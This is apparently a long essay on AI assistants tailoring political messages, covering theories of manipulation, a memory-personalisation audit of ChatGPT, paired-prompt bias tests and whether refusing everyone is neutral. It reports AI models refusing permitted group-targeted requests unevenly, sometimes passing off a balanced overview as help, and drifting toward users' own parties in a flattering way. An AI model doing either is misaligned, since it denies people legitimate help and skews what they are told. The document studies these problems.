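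The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates how many tactics the word "manipulation" can cover. Irving has failed to persuade Tonya by argument, so he might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag her, or draw her attention to something she fears and make the fear worse. People could reasonably call any of these manipulation, but it is hard to find one feature they all share. Most definitions treat manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, as a kind of trickery, or as a kind of pressure.

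### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert, in their sense, if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. They think manipulation's deepest harm is to autonomy, people's control over their own choices. Their *Online Manipulation* (2019) discusses cases including advertisements aimed at vulnerable teenagers and the use of personality profiles in elections.

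The op-ed for conservatives does not fit this definition well. The campaigner signs it, and readers know that the campaigner is trying to change their minds. They may not know that the campaigner chose stewardship because it appeals to people like them. If they found out, they could still ask whether the bill protects the land, and the answer would be the same. Caring about the land also isn't a weakness in anyone's decision-making. The definition would fit better if the op-ed used conservative vocabulary to suggest that its author shared the readers' politics, because few readers would notice that influence.

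The organiser chose older homeowners for the leaflet because they are easy to frighten, so it clearly exploits a weakness. It is less clear that the influence is hidden. The party's name is on the leaflet, and the homeowners can feel themselves becoming alarmed, but they can't see why they got it and the young couple next door didn't.

Critics of the view that manipulation must be hidden point out that much of it happens in the open, as with nagging and peer pressure. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) discusses the "Daisy" advertisement from Lyndon Johnson's 1964 American presidential campaign. It showed a small child counting flower petals just before a nuclear explosion, and suggested that Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, was likely to start a nuclear war. Some philosophers say that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but Johnson's intention to frighten voters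 was obvious. If the advertisement was manipulative, as many people think, something other than secrecy made it so.

### Leading people into error

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) gives an account that handles the Daisy advertisement better. On this account, a person's beliefs should ideally be true, their attention should go to what matters most for the choice, and their emotions should suit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to make them fall short of these ideals. The philosopher Anne Barnhill later proposed a similar definition, but added that the shortfall is typically, or probably, against the person's own interests.

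On this account, frightening people is not manipulative in itself. A graphic warning about smoking may leave a smoker exactly as worried as they should be. If the other side's plan would allow six-storey blocks on the homeowners' streets, some alarm is appropriate. But if the plan would allow them only beside a railway station two miles away, a picture of a tower looming over a bungalow makes the homeowners more afraid than the facts justify, even if the caption is accurate.

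The op-ed is more likely to mislead readers through what it emphasizes. Suppose the climate bill spends 2% of its budget on home solar panels and most of the rest on replacing power stations. An op-ed mostly about the self-reliance that home panels offer could be accurate in every sentence and still mislead readers about what the bill mainly does. The campaigner can lead with self-reliance, but should also tell readers about the power stations.

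Barnhill's addition matters when a misleading op-ed wins support for a bill that happens to benefit its readers. Noggle would still count the op-ed as manipulative, while Barnhill might not. Noggle's version seems better suited to politics, because whether a bill benefits people is usually what they are arguing about.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a manipulator has to regard the belief or emotion they encourage as faulty. If so, an organiser who sincerely expects a housing plan to bring ruin wouldn't be manipulating anyone, however exaggerated the leaflet. Others go by whether the belief or emotion really is faulty. This test is more useful to an assistant, because it can compare the leaflet with the housing plan but can't see what the organiser believes. Noggle adds that dozens of people may work on one advertisement, so it isn't obvious whose beliefs count.

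The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes stricter conditions, which Noggle summarises. Speakers should offer only the reasons that persuade them, and arouse only emotions that they feel themselves on the same grounds. They should also aim for truth or agreement, not just victory. A politician might fear immigration because immigrants may one day vote for the other party, but get voters to fear immigrants as criminals. This breaks Dowding's conditions, even though both fears are genuine, because the grounds differ.

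Many reframed messages would also break Dowding's conditions. The atheist writing to his devout aunt offers her reasons that are not his own. But a message that breaks the conditions isn't necessarily manipulative, because they describe only persuasion that is certainly free of manipulation. If the atheist says he is reasoning from his aunt's beliefs, as Rawls required, he has disguised nothing. The conditions are more useful for telling two climate campaigners apart. One thinks self-reliance is a real but minor benefit of the bill. The other thinks the self-reliance argument is nonsense that conservatives will fall for, and so fits the philosopher Claudia Mills's description of a manipulator as someone who knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones.

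Pressure can be manipulative without hiding anything or misleading anyone. In an example from the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the intimidated patient takes it without being convinced. The letter to the aunt could work the same way if it said, "I would find it hard to visit someone who wants to turn refugees away." That may be true, but it gives her a reason to agree that has nothing to do with refugees and that a stranger's op-ed couldn't give her.

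### Four questions about a message

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill has since argued that for many practical purposes people don't need to agree on a definition of manipulation. They can identify what prompted a complaint of manipulation and ask whether that is a problem. An assistant could do this with four questions, though a determined writer can get around any one of them.

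The simplest test for manipulation is whether the claims are true. This would rule out invented crime figures but not the Willie Horton advertisement, which was about a real man and real crimes. A leaflet could also truthfully report three burglaries near a new housing estate without mentioning that there were four the year before the builders arrived. And a false claim isn't always manipulative, because a campaigner may have honestly misread a bill.

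An assistant can also ask whether the value is relevant to the policy. Stewardship is relevant to a climate bill because the bill affects the land. A writer can check by finishing the sentence "This bill serves stewardship because..." with something true and specific. But people disagree about what is relevant. Someone who thinks marriage strengthens the nation may see the patriotism of gay couples as a reason to let them marry. Someone else may think it irrelevant, since unpatriotic couples have the same rights. An assistant that insisted on its own view of relevance would be taking a side. This test also allows the ugly argument that uninsured people spread infection, since infection is relevant to health insurance.

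The next question is whether the message would still work if its readers saw the versions sent to others. The philosopher Alan Strudler holds that an influence is manipulative if it works only because the person doesn't know how it works. A landlord who has been promised no rent control would stop believing the party after reading its text to tenants. The stewardship op-ed would still work, because a conservative who came across the same campaigner's article about fairness in a liberal newspaper would learn that the bill has more than one thing in its favour.

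Some harmless messages would fail this test. Churchgoers would like a warm note less once they had seen equally warm notes to gun owners and cyclists, even if the candidate meant all three. Voters in Hersh and Schaffner's experiments penalised candidates for appealing to other groups even when they had not caught them in a contradiction. It is therefore better to ask whether comparing the messages would expose a falsehood or a broken promise than whether it would annoy people.

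Some harmful messages would also pass. The homeowners may be just as frightened after reading the cheerful leaflet for students. Pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of matched advertisements, so by Strudler's standard that advantage does not seem to depend on ignorance. Either such advertisements are harmless, or knowing about an influence isn't always enough to resist it. The second explanation is plausible, since people still jump at horror films they know are fiction.

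The last question is whether the message exploits a vulnerability. The organiser asked for something that plays on fears, which counts against the leaflet. But a vulnerability can look like an ordinary concern. Someone who bought a house for its quiet street has good reason to care about noise. James Fishkin, whom Noggle quotes, offers a definition that helps to separate the two: a manipulative message is intended to change people's views in a way they would not accept if they thought about it under good conditions. A homeowner who would still oppose the housing plan after calmly reading the planning documents has an ordinary concern, while one who would lose interest was probably just frightened.

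Treating whole groups as vulnerable is risky. The writer Sarah Skwire criticised the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller for calling sales practices manipulative because they thought the customers' choices were irrational. An assistant could make the same mistake by assuming that any pensioner who objects to new housing must have been misled by a scare story.

The op-ed passes all four questions if it is accurate, explains how the bill serves stewardship, says what the bill mainly does, and would hold up if readers compared it with the campaigner's other articles. As the organiser has described it, the leaflet fails the question about vulnerability, even if every fact in it is correct. A leaflet that set out which streets the plan affects and what builders could put there might pass all four and still worry people a great deal.

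An assistant can usually judge from the request and the draft whether an appeal is relevant or exploitative, and it can check many of the facts. It can compare versions only if it sees them. The campaign worker who asks for all forty text messages at once makes this easier, because the assistant can point out that message 12 contradicts message 31.

A manipulative message may still be justified, since most philosophers allow exceptions to the rule against manipulation, such as an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A climate campaigner has a weaker case, even if the stakes feel just as high, because the campaigner has months and can argue openly, while the interrogator may have only minutes and no honest method that works. Democratic governments also get their legitimacy from the consent of the governed, and Noggle notes that manipulation appears to undermine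 that consent. If it does, a campaigner who wins by manipulation makes the victory less legitimate.

### Addressing people as members of a group

An honest message can still insult readers if it assumes that they must care about stewardship because they are conservatives. The assumption will be false for some. Others may resent it even though it is true of them, because they would rather be treated as people who have thought about the subject than as examples of a type.

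Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) warn in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* that without careful prompting, language models tend to produce caricatures that exaggerate a group's stereotypical traits. People also misjudge their political opponents. In research that Summerfield and colleagues cite, American Republicans believed that 32% of Democrats were LGBTQ (the true figure was 6%), and Democrats believed that 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year (the true figure was 2%). A liberal who asks an assistant for something conservatives will like may therefore add their own mistakes to the model's. Newer models may caricature groups less, but a model given only a group label still has to guess everything else about the audience.

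Defenders of tailoring can reply that every writer has some reader in mind. The environmental op-eds that Feinberg and Willer analysed relied mostly on liberal values, yet many of the writers probably thought they were addressing everyone. A message that seems general to its author may suit people like the author, so declining to tailor it does not make it neutral. Summerfield and colleagues also note that microtargeting could increase political participation and interest in topics relevant to minority voters.

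This reply shows that assumptions about readers are unavoidable, but not that they are all acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about nudges, small changes in how choices are presented that steer people towards one option. Some defend nudges because every choice has to be presented somehow. But passengers on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into one another, and a man still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door. A better defence of the stewardship op-ed is that it gives readers a reason they can examine and reject.

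Writers can avoid much of the insult by appealing to the value instead of the group. With "If you want to leave your land in good condition for your children," readers can decide whether the sentence describes them, while a writer who says "As a conservative, you want to leave your land in good condition" assumes it does because of their politics. The op-ed loses nothing by using the first wording, which also suits liberal readers.

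Rewording helps less with the forty text messages. If one segment is "Hispanic women over 60", the assistant has to infer what these women value from their ethnicity, sex and age, and they may have little else in common. The campaign could improve the message by telling the assistant what women in that segment have said to canvassers. The aunt's relative can easily provide this kind of detail. The assistant learns more about her from "She has volunteered at a food bank for twenty years" than from "devout", and relies less on stereotypes.

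### When the user is the audience

The 67-year-old Baptist Republican asked to be persuaded, so he seems to have consented to tailoring. Consent often makes influence acceptable, as when people go to a play expecting it to work on their emotions. The philosopher Sarah Buss goes further and argues that people who value their autonomy would not reject all manipulation, since much of it is harmless and some, as in courtship, is valuable.

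But he asked for arguments that fit him, and that doesn't amount to consenting to made-up statistics. A magician's audience also agrees to some deception, but it ends with the show, whereas this man may later vote based on a false belief about immigration.

He has also consented only to the use of the information he offered. Suppose the assistant remembers from an earlier conversation that his wife has died, and builds its case around his loneliness. He mentioned his age, faith and party for this purpose, but not his grief. An emotional appeal about immigration itself is different. He might want to know what it is like to wait years for a visa, and if a true account moves him, he is responding to something relevant to the issue.

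Medical ethicists generally hold that a patient's consent must be informed and free from manipulation. A user who asks to be persuaded may not realise how persuasive a long, fluent conversation can be, even when some of its claims are inaccurate. An assistant can say at the start that it will argue one side, be careful with its facts, and offer to give the best counterarguments afterwards. With those safeguards, the user's request is sufficient consent for honest tailoring based on what they have volunteered.

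In 2025, OpenAI responded to such requests by saying that the user might be posing as the person they want to manipulate. An assistant can't tell whether they are, but how much this matters depends on what an impostor would gain.

If the assistant's arguments are honest, the impostor gets an honest case for more immigration, written for Baptists. Sending it to real Baptists wrongs them only if tailored persuasion is wrong even when it is honest, and neither Susser and colleagues' definition nor Noggle's gives much reason to think so. OpenAI's reply therefore can't justify a ban on tailoring by itself, because how people would get around a ban matters only if there is already a good reason to have one.

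The reply is stronger when the user wants a finished text. A campaigner posing as a Baptist can ask for "the letter that would change my mind" and send it to a thousand people. A conversation is harder to reuse because the assistant responds to what this particular person says. The campaigner would have to invent a Baptist's objections and hope that real Baptists shared them.

OpenAI's worry is also serious when a user asks for something exploitative. A user might write, "I live alone and panic about crime, so scare me into changing my vote." The user could easily be describing a neighbour. But the assistant should refuse even if the user is telling the truth, because frightening someone who panics is a poor way to help them think. If the assistant only uses appeals with the real person that it would also put in a letter to him, an impostor gains nothing by pretending to be him.

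### Tailoring that nobody requested

An assistant can also tailor its political answers without being asked. ChatGPT's memory feature draws on a user's past conversations to shape later answers, even if the user never told it to remember anything. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an audit by Princeton University researchers of how this affects answers about elections.

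The researchers recruited 160 American ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races and ran the audit from 31 October to 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections. Participants first described their politics to the researchers, who did not share this with ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent questions through each participant's own account. Some questions were factual, such as where Ohio's Senate candidates stood on corporate corruption. Others asked for advice, such as whom to vote for in Texas if the cost of living mattered most.

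The researchers put every question to each participant's ChatGPT account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. They repeated the questions to measure how much ChatGPT's answers vary by chance. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans) without being told which answers had used memory.

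Personalised and non-personalised answers differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two non-personalised answers differed from each other, which is only about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The effect on slant was largest for questions about the news.

The judges found that ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The slant seemed to come mainly from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone.

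Individual answers could change much more than the average. With memory off, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0. With memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. For a Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices, the rating went from −1.5 with memory off to 0 with it on, so a shift towards the user's party can make an answer more balanced.

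The researchers call these results preliminary. They measured ChatGPT's answers, not whether the answers changed anyone's opinion. They may also have underestimated personalisation, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and rough location even with memory off.

The lean may come from flattery. Summerfield and colleagues warned in 2024 that personalised models might flatter users' preconceptions, because the people who rate answers during training tend to reward those that echo their own views. A more innocent explanation is that ChatGPT emphasises subjects the user has raised before. For example, it may say more about farm policy to someone who has often asked about milk prices, and that emphasis may happen to favour one party. The average figures fit either explanation.

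A lean this small would hardly matter in a leaflet, because readers know whose side a leaflet is on and can allow for it. Someone who asks an AI assistant where the candidates stand wants information and has no reason to suspect a lean. They also see only one answer, so they are unlikely to notice what it left out. Between 8% and 40% of American adults say they have used AI for information about elections, depending on how pollsters ask, so a slight lean could reach many people.

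It also matters whether tailoring challenges or reinforces a person's view. The 67-year-old asked for arguments against his own view, whereas an assistant drawing on memory would tend to give him slightly more support for it without being asked.

This influence is hidden in the sense that concerns Susser and colleagues, but it is less clear that it counts as manipulation, since it may be that nobody at OpenAI intended the lean. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intention, and the question matters more as software learns ways of influencing people that its designers did not foresee. Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are careless about whether their influence reveals good reasons to people. On that view, a company that checks for a political lean and tries to correct it is much less open to the charge of manipulation than one that never checks.

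OpenAI's rules don't clearly deal with the problem. Newsroom America reports that the Model Spec of October 2026 has a new subsection on how a model should use memories and other context to understand what people want. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should work this information in silently or naturally where possible. That is fine when a vegetarian asks for a recipe, but when someone asks about an election, doing it silently hides the tailoring from them.

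The 2025 rule against political targeting wouldn't have helped much either, because it covered content "specifically designed to manipulate", which an accidental change of emphasis is not. ChatGPT could have followed that rule by declining to tailor its arguments for the father who asked, and still have slanted an ordinary answer towards his party.

An assistant could avoid this by not using what it remembers about a user in political answers unless the user asks it to. It could also tell the user when it has done so, for example by saying, "I've concentrated on farm policy because you've told me about your dairy herd." The farmer would then know the answer had been tailored to him and could ask what it left out.

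## Is tailoring help fair between parties and groups?

An assistant can respect its readers' judgment and still give one party better help than another. For example, it may write a lively leaflet for one party and a dull one for the other, or accept one party's request and refuse the other's. Most people would call that unfair, but they agree much less about what fair treatment would be. They may want every side to get the same rule, the same quality of help, or the same effect on its chances of winning.

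### Three standards that can conflict

An assistant can apply the same rule to every party and still give one party better help than another. Suppose a Tenants' Party and a Ratepayers' Party are contesting a city election, and the assistant will write an honest message for any group that either party names. The Tenants' Party asks for a letter to Catholics and gets one that draws accurately on church teaching. The Ratepayers' Party asks for a letter to students and gets a string of slang followed by a warning that many people disagree.

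Even if the company fixes this, the results may be unequal. Suppose the Ratepayers' Party has 200,000 phone numbers and the Tenants' Party has 5,000. Equally good texts will help the Ratepayers far more. To give both parties the same boost, the company would have to write worse texts for the Ratepayers or refuse some of their requests, which would break the other two standards.

A rule that applies equally to every party can also hurt one more than the others. A ban on messages for religious groups would most hurt the party that relies on churchgoers. And if a model has less information about one group than another, treating all requests identically will produce worse messages for that group. For example, the assistant might have to ask its users more questions about Catholics than about students to write equally well for both.

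AI companies mostly aim to help each side equally well. Anthropic, for example, says it trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour. A company can check this by comparing the answers each side gets. To measure the effect on each side's chances, it would have to know how campaigns used the messages and how people then voted.

### Testing quality with paired prompts

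A paired-prompt test gives a model the same request for two opposing sides and compares the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes one with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The tasks include writing a persuasive essay, evaluating the evidence for a position and telling a funny story that supports it.

A second AI model compares the two answers and rates either one as better or both as similarly helpful. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical description of the test, the grader assesses arguments on their evidence and how compelling they are. The score is the percentage of pairs it rates similarly helpful. The test also measures how often the tested model refuses and how often it mentions opposing views, but these don't count toward the main score.

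In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Those scores are high, but on 1,350 pairs, a score of 95% would leave about 68 in which one side got the better answer. The score doesn't show whether those pairs split evenly between left and right or nearly all favour one side.

The prompts do not seem to include group-targeted requests. Anthropic built them from tasks and topics, and its description does not mention varying the audience. The test covers requests for an essay in favour of gun control, but apparently not for one aimed at rural hunters. So the scores are only indirect evidence about tailored messages.

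Models might be less even-handed when they tailor messages to a group. In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model was more even-handed than the older Opus 4.8 mainly on prompts that ask it to argue for a position. Opus 4.8 had more often treated one side more fully or attached disclaimers to only one of two opposing essays. Group-targeted messages are also persuasive writing, and mentioning a group could make a model more cautious.

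Claude's training may add to that wariness. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained its models on a set of character traits that includes refusing to produce rhetoric people could use for "targeting strategies based on political ideology". The company calls this training experimental and often revises the traits. A model with this trait might hesitate to write the op-ed for conservatives, and the published scores don't show whether it would hesitate equally over one for liberals. Anthropic's election tests don't show this either. In July 2026 they included a scenario on psychographic voter targeting (choosing messages by voters' personalities and values), but it tests whether Claude resists misuse, not whether it treats both parties alike.

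Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same pairs in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They report scores of 91% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 90% for GPT-5.5, 82% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 53% for xAI's Grok 4.3. An earlier Grok model had scored 96% in Anthropic's own run, so a good score for one version doesn't guarantee that the next will score well.

Phan and colleagues also built a stricter test from 50 pairs of opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. One AI judge rated each answer's helpfulness, and another checked whether the two answers in a pair used similar rhetoric. GPT-5.5 scored 76% for helpfulness and 38% for similar rhetoric, and none of the leading models they tested reached 50% on rhetoric. A model can evidently write two helpful answers and still hedge one more heavily, and a campaigner who sees only one answer would not notice the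 difference.

The results also depend on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5, when it graded a sample of the answers, sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but had not done what the user asked. A pair could therefore pass even if a campaigner asked for a leaflet and got a balanced overview, which is in effect a refusal.

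### A small test for group-targeted messages

A researcher could start by asking a model for a progressive message aimed at evangelicals, such as a case for admitting more refugees, and a conservative one aimed at young urban voters, such as a case for admitting fewer. Each audience may lean the other way. But if the model writes only the message for young urban voters, the researcher can't tell whether it refused the other because of the progressive cause or the religious audience.

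The solution is to request both messages for each audience, and also with no audience named. The table shows invented results for a model that received each request 20 times.

| Message | No audience named | Evangelicals | Young urban voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit more refugees | 20 written | 12 written | 19 written |
| Admit fewer refugees | 20 written | 11 written | 18 written |

The model was fair between the parties but not between the groups. It helped both parties almost equally with every audience, but it wrote 93% of the messages requested for young urban voters and only 58% of those for evangelicals, so comparing only the parties would miss this gap.

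If the model readily wrote progressive messages for young urban voters and conservative ones for evangelicals, but resisted swapping the audiences, it would be treating moral reframing as suspicious. It would help campaigns rally their own supporters but hinder them from persuading anyone else.

Ten issues would give 60 requests. Three wordings of each request and five attempts at each wording would give 900 answers, a manageable number. The wordings should include both fixed templates and AI-written prompts, because *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) suggests that models may hedge more on AI-written ones. The same paper objects that tests of writing help mostly measure whether a model follows instructions, and so reveal little about its own political stance. That is a fair objection to using them to study a model's stance, but it doesn't apply here, because a campaigner wants to know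 whether the assistant will follow the instruction.

The researcher also has to control what the model is told about the user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models and found that all of them shifted their answers much more for a user described as a conservative Republican than for one described as a progressive. Most of the models seemed to answer an unidentified user as if the user wanted an answer Democrats would like, so describing the user as progressive changed little. In the refugee test, the volunteer could mention no party in the first round of requests and name one in the second.

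Grading the messages is harder than counting them. An AI grader can check the facts and look for disclaimers that appear in only one side's messages, but evangelicals can better judge whether a letter to evangelicals sounds like a caricature. Recruiting such judges is feasible. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) had 7,434 people rate 1,600 AI answers to political prompts and counted a model as neutral if people on both sides approved of its answers. Every model except Grok got more approval from liberals than from conservatives.

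### Why AI beat consultants only on right-leaning messages

One experiment seems to show that AI help favours the right. In their study of messages written in a party's voice, Hackenburg and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with professional political consultants. The table shows how many percentage points more persuasive GPT-4's messages were than the consultants', with a minus sign where the consultants did better.

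| Position | Usual side | GPT-4 in the voice of the reader's party | GPT-4 with no assigned role |
|---|---|---|---|
| American elections are rigged | Right | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| Deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration | Right | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| Vaccine mandates are a bad response to pandemics | Right | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| American elections are not rigged | Left | −1.6 | 0.9 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | Left | −1.1 | −0.1 |
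| Vaccine mandates are a good response | Left | 1.2 | 1.5 |

All the differences on right-leaning positions were statistically significant, although the 3.4-point difference on deportations would not remain so after correcting for the number of comparisons. None of the differences on left-leaning positions was significant.

The most likely explanation is that all eight consultants were Democrats, as the researchers had trouble recruiting conservative ones. The consultants may have put less effort into arguments they disliked. To check this, the researchers compared message lengths and found that the consultants' right-leaning messages were about as long as their left-leaning ones and as GPT-4's. But length is a crude measure of effort, and the consultants may have been worse at arguing for things they didn't believe. The researchers accept that conservative consultants might have done as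 well as GPT-4 on the same positions.

The sample of human writing was also tiny, with three messages for each position. One excellent or dreadful message could shift a result considerably.

So the experiment doesn't show that AI gives Republicans an advantage, because a Republican campaign would not normally hire Democrats to write about deportation. To find out whom AI helps more, researchers would have to compare its messages with those written by each party's own staff. The results do suggest that having to argue for the other side hampered GPT-4 less than it hampers people. That could help any campaign whose staff dislike the argument most likely to work, such as climate campaigners who find appeals to patriotism embarrassing.

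### Models know some groups better than others

A model can help two groups equally often but portray one of them less accurately. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues had four models fill in a moral foundations questionnaire, first as a liberal and then as a conservative, and compared the answers with those of real people. On a six-point scale, the models' average answers as liberals were within 0.3 points of real liberals' on every foundation. Their average answers as conservatives were off by 0.4 to 0.8 points.

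The models portrayed conservatives less accurately when given more detail. The researchers wrote short biographies, such as one of a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in a small Iowa town, and asked the models to answer as these people. The conservative characters overrated authority and sanctity by about 1.4 points each, more than any human group in the comparison. The largest error for the liberal characters was about 0.5 points.

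All four models are now old, and some, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were small even for their time. The human answers came from volunteers in a study published in 2009. Newer models may do better, but the problem is directly relevant to requests like the op-ed for conservatives.

When a model's picture of conservatives is less accurate than its picture of liberals, progressives may suffer most. A conservative who asks for a letter to fellow conservatives will probably notice if it overemphasizes obedience and purity, and will correct it. A progressive may think the same letter is accurate and send it, whereas a conservative writing to liberals gets a more accurate draft. Progressives may therefore get worse help persuading the other side, while conservative readers get clumsier letters. Both groups have reason to complain, but a test that compares only the parties would miss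 the harm to readers.

### Voters whom campaigns court or ignore

Campaigns have always given some voters more attention than others. They concentrate on people who might change their minds or need encouragement to vote, and on groups large enough to justify the cost of a leaflet. Someone in a safe district, or one of 900 Vietnamese speakers in a large city, may not hear from any campaign.

AI assistants could reduce this inequality by making tailoring faster. If an assistant can draft a leaflet about the city budget for Vietnamese shopkeepers in a few minutes, a party no longer needs thousands of such voters to justify the effort. Assistants could also increase the inequality if campaigns spend the time they save on more versions for the same swing voters. We can't tell from the persuasion experiments which is more likely, because researchers, not campaigns, chose who received the messages.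 The shopkeepers also gain little from a tailored leaflet if the party changes only its wording. They would gain more from a canvasser who reported their complaints about parking to the party.

A filter can create a different inequality by refusing messages for some groups more often than for others. For example, when Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to attack Christianity, it produced a long list of harms, but it declined the matching request about Islam as "a blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique of particular doctrines and practices.

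One defense of this is that Muslims are a minority in most Western countries and face more hostility there. But the same caution could work against Muslims if it spread to friendly messages. A model that has learned to be careful whenever Islam and politics appear together might refuse to write a candidate's letter to Muslim parents about school meals, yet write one to Catholic parents. Phan and colleagues' example shows that a model can handle parallel requests about two religions differently, but it concerns criticism of a religion, not messages for its members, so it doesn't show that models treat such letters differently.

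Race could have a similar effect. One of OpenAI's examples of a forbidden request in 2025 was the letter to 32-year-old Black men. A model that learned from such examples might refuse requests that mention "Black" more often than requests that mention "suburban homeowners", although the rule covered both. The campaign worker with forty segments would then get the versions for homeowners and commuters, but would have to write the ones for ethnic minorities without help or leave them out.

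### When people believe the AI is biased

Even if an assistant gives every side equally good help, its arguments may not work equally well on people who distrust it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* with 2,144 Americans who each held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up.

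Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others also read about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. The researchers used only true facts and real photographs. Republicans read that Altman had compared Donald Trump to Hitler, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

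Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The milder warning reduced the effect by 23%. A general notice that AI systems can be biased, which didn't mention a direction, made no detectable difference.

People who read the stronger warning stayed interested in the conversation, writing more and arguing back more than the control group. They were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

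The warnings did not have significantly different effects on Democrats and Republicans. But among people who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. If that belief reduces persuasion in ordinary life, as the warnings did in the experiment, the 67-year-old Baptist Republican will be harder to persuade than a Democrat who asks for the same help, however good the arguments are.

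Everyone in the experiment talked to the same model with the same instructions, so the drop came entirely from what people believed about it. A company's model could therefore score perfectly on a paired-prompt test and still be less persuasive with one party's supporters. This problem mostly doesn't affect the op-ed and the letter to the aunt, because their readers see a human author. The experiment was short and dealt with factual mistakes, and arguments about values might produce a different result.

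### Is refusing everyone neutral?

Refusing every group-targeted request may appeal to a company worried about these problems, because it would apply one rule to all parties and never write a better letter for one than for another. As Phan and colleagues read Anthropic's paired-prompt test, a model that declines both requests in a pair can count as even-handed when neither request is acceptable. *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, argues that true political neutrality is impossible and that developers can only approximate it. Uniform refusal seems to be an easy way to do that.

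Refusing to tailor for anyone meets the standard of equal rules, but it meets the standard of equal quality only because nobody gets tailored help. Anthropic describes a higher standard for its test, expecting an unbiased model to engage with any political request that isn't harmful. Phan and colleagues also measure helpfulness separately, because a model could otherwise look balanced by being cautious about everything.

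Refusing to tailor messages also affects parties' chances unequally, since a party that pays consultants keeps whatever advantage tailoring gives it. Helping every party has unequal effects too, because the Ratepayers' Party can send its tailored texts to 40 times as many phones as the Tenants' Party. Which policy favours the richer party depends on whether AI replaces consultants or makes them more productive.

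Parties also differ in how many kinds of voter they need. A party whose supporters mostly live in the same villages and do similar work can reach them with one leaflet, but a party that depends on a coalition of students, immigrant shopkeepers and retired miners would benefit more from a separate leaflet for each group. An assistant that writes only for general audiences therefore disadvantages the party with more varied supporters more, even if both parties have the same budget.

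If an assistant refuses to tailor a message, the campaigner is left with a general one, which may suit some readers better than others. Liberals approved of most models' answers more than conservatives did, which suggests that a model's usual style may appeal more to liberals. If so, a rule against tailoring would stop the assistant from adjusting that style for conservatives when a conservative campaigner asks. The evidence is weak, however, because people in that study rated answers to political prompts from Reddit users, not campaign leaflets. And in the comparison with consultants, GPT-4's general messages did well on right-leaning positions.

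A company could try to correct these inequalities by helping weaker parties more. It would have to decide which parties were weak, how much help would make up for a small budget, and when to stop. It would also have to refuse a pensioner volunteering for the larger party while helping a professional working for the smaller one. Few voters would trust a company that did this, and the perceived-bias experiment suggests their distrust would make its assistant less persuasive.

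Equal effect is therefore a poor rule for individual requests, but a company still has good reason to check how a general policy would affect each party before adopting it. A company considering a ban on group-targeted messages can ask which parties already have consultants, which depend on many small groups, and which have voters whom the assistant's general messages fit badly. If it still chooses the ban, it can defend it as a limit on a practice it considers harmful, but not as neutral, because refusing affects some parties more than others.

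## Do refusals change what campaigns send?

A company's ban on writing political messages for particular groups protects voters only if its assistant follows the ban and campaigns can't easily get the same messages elsewhere. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, ChatGPT followed such a ban only some of the time, and campaigns had plenty of other tools. Refusals therefore probably did little to change what well-funded campaigns sent. They may affect volunteers and small campaigns more, because those groups have fewer alternatives.

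### Whether assistants follow the rules

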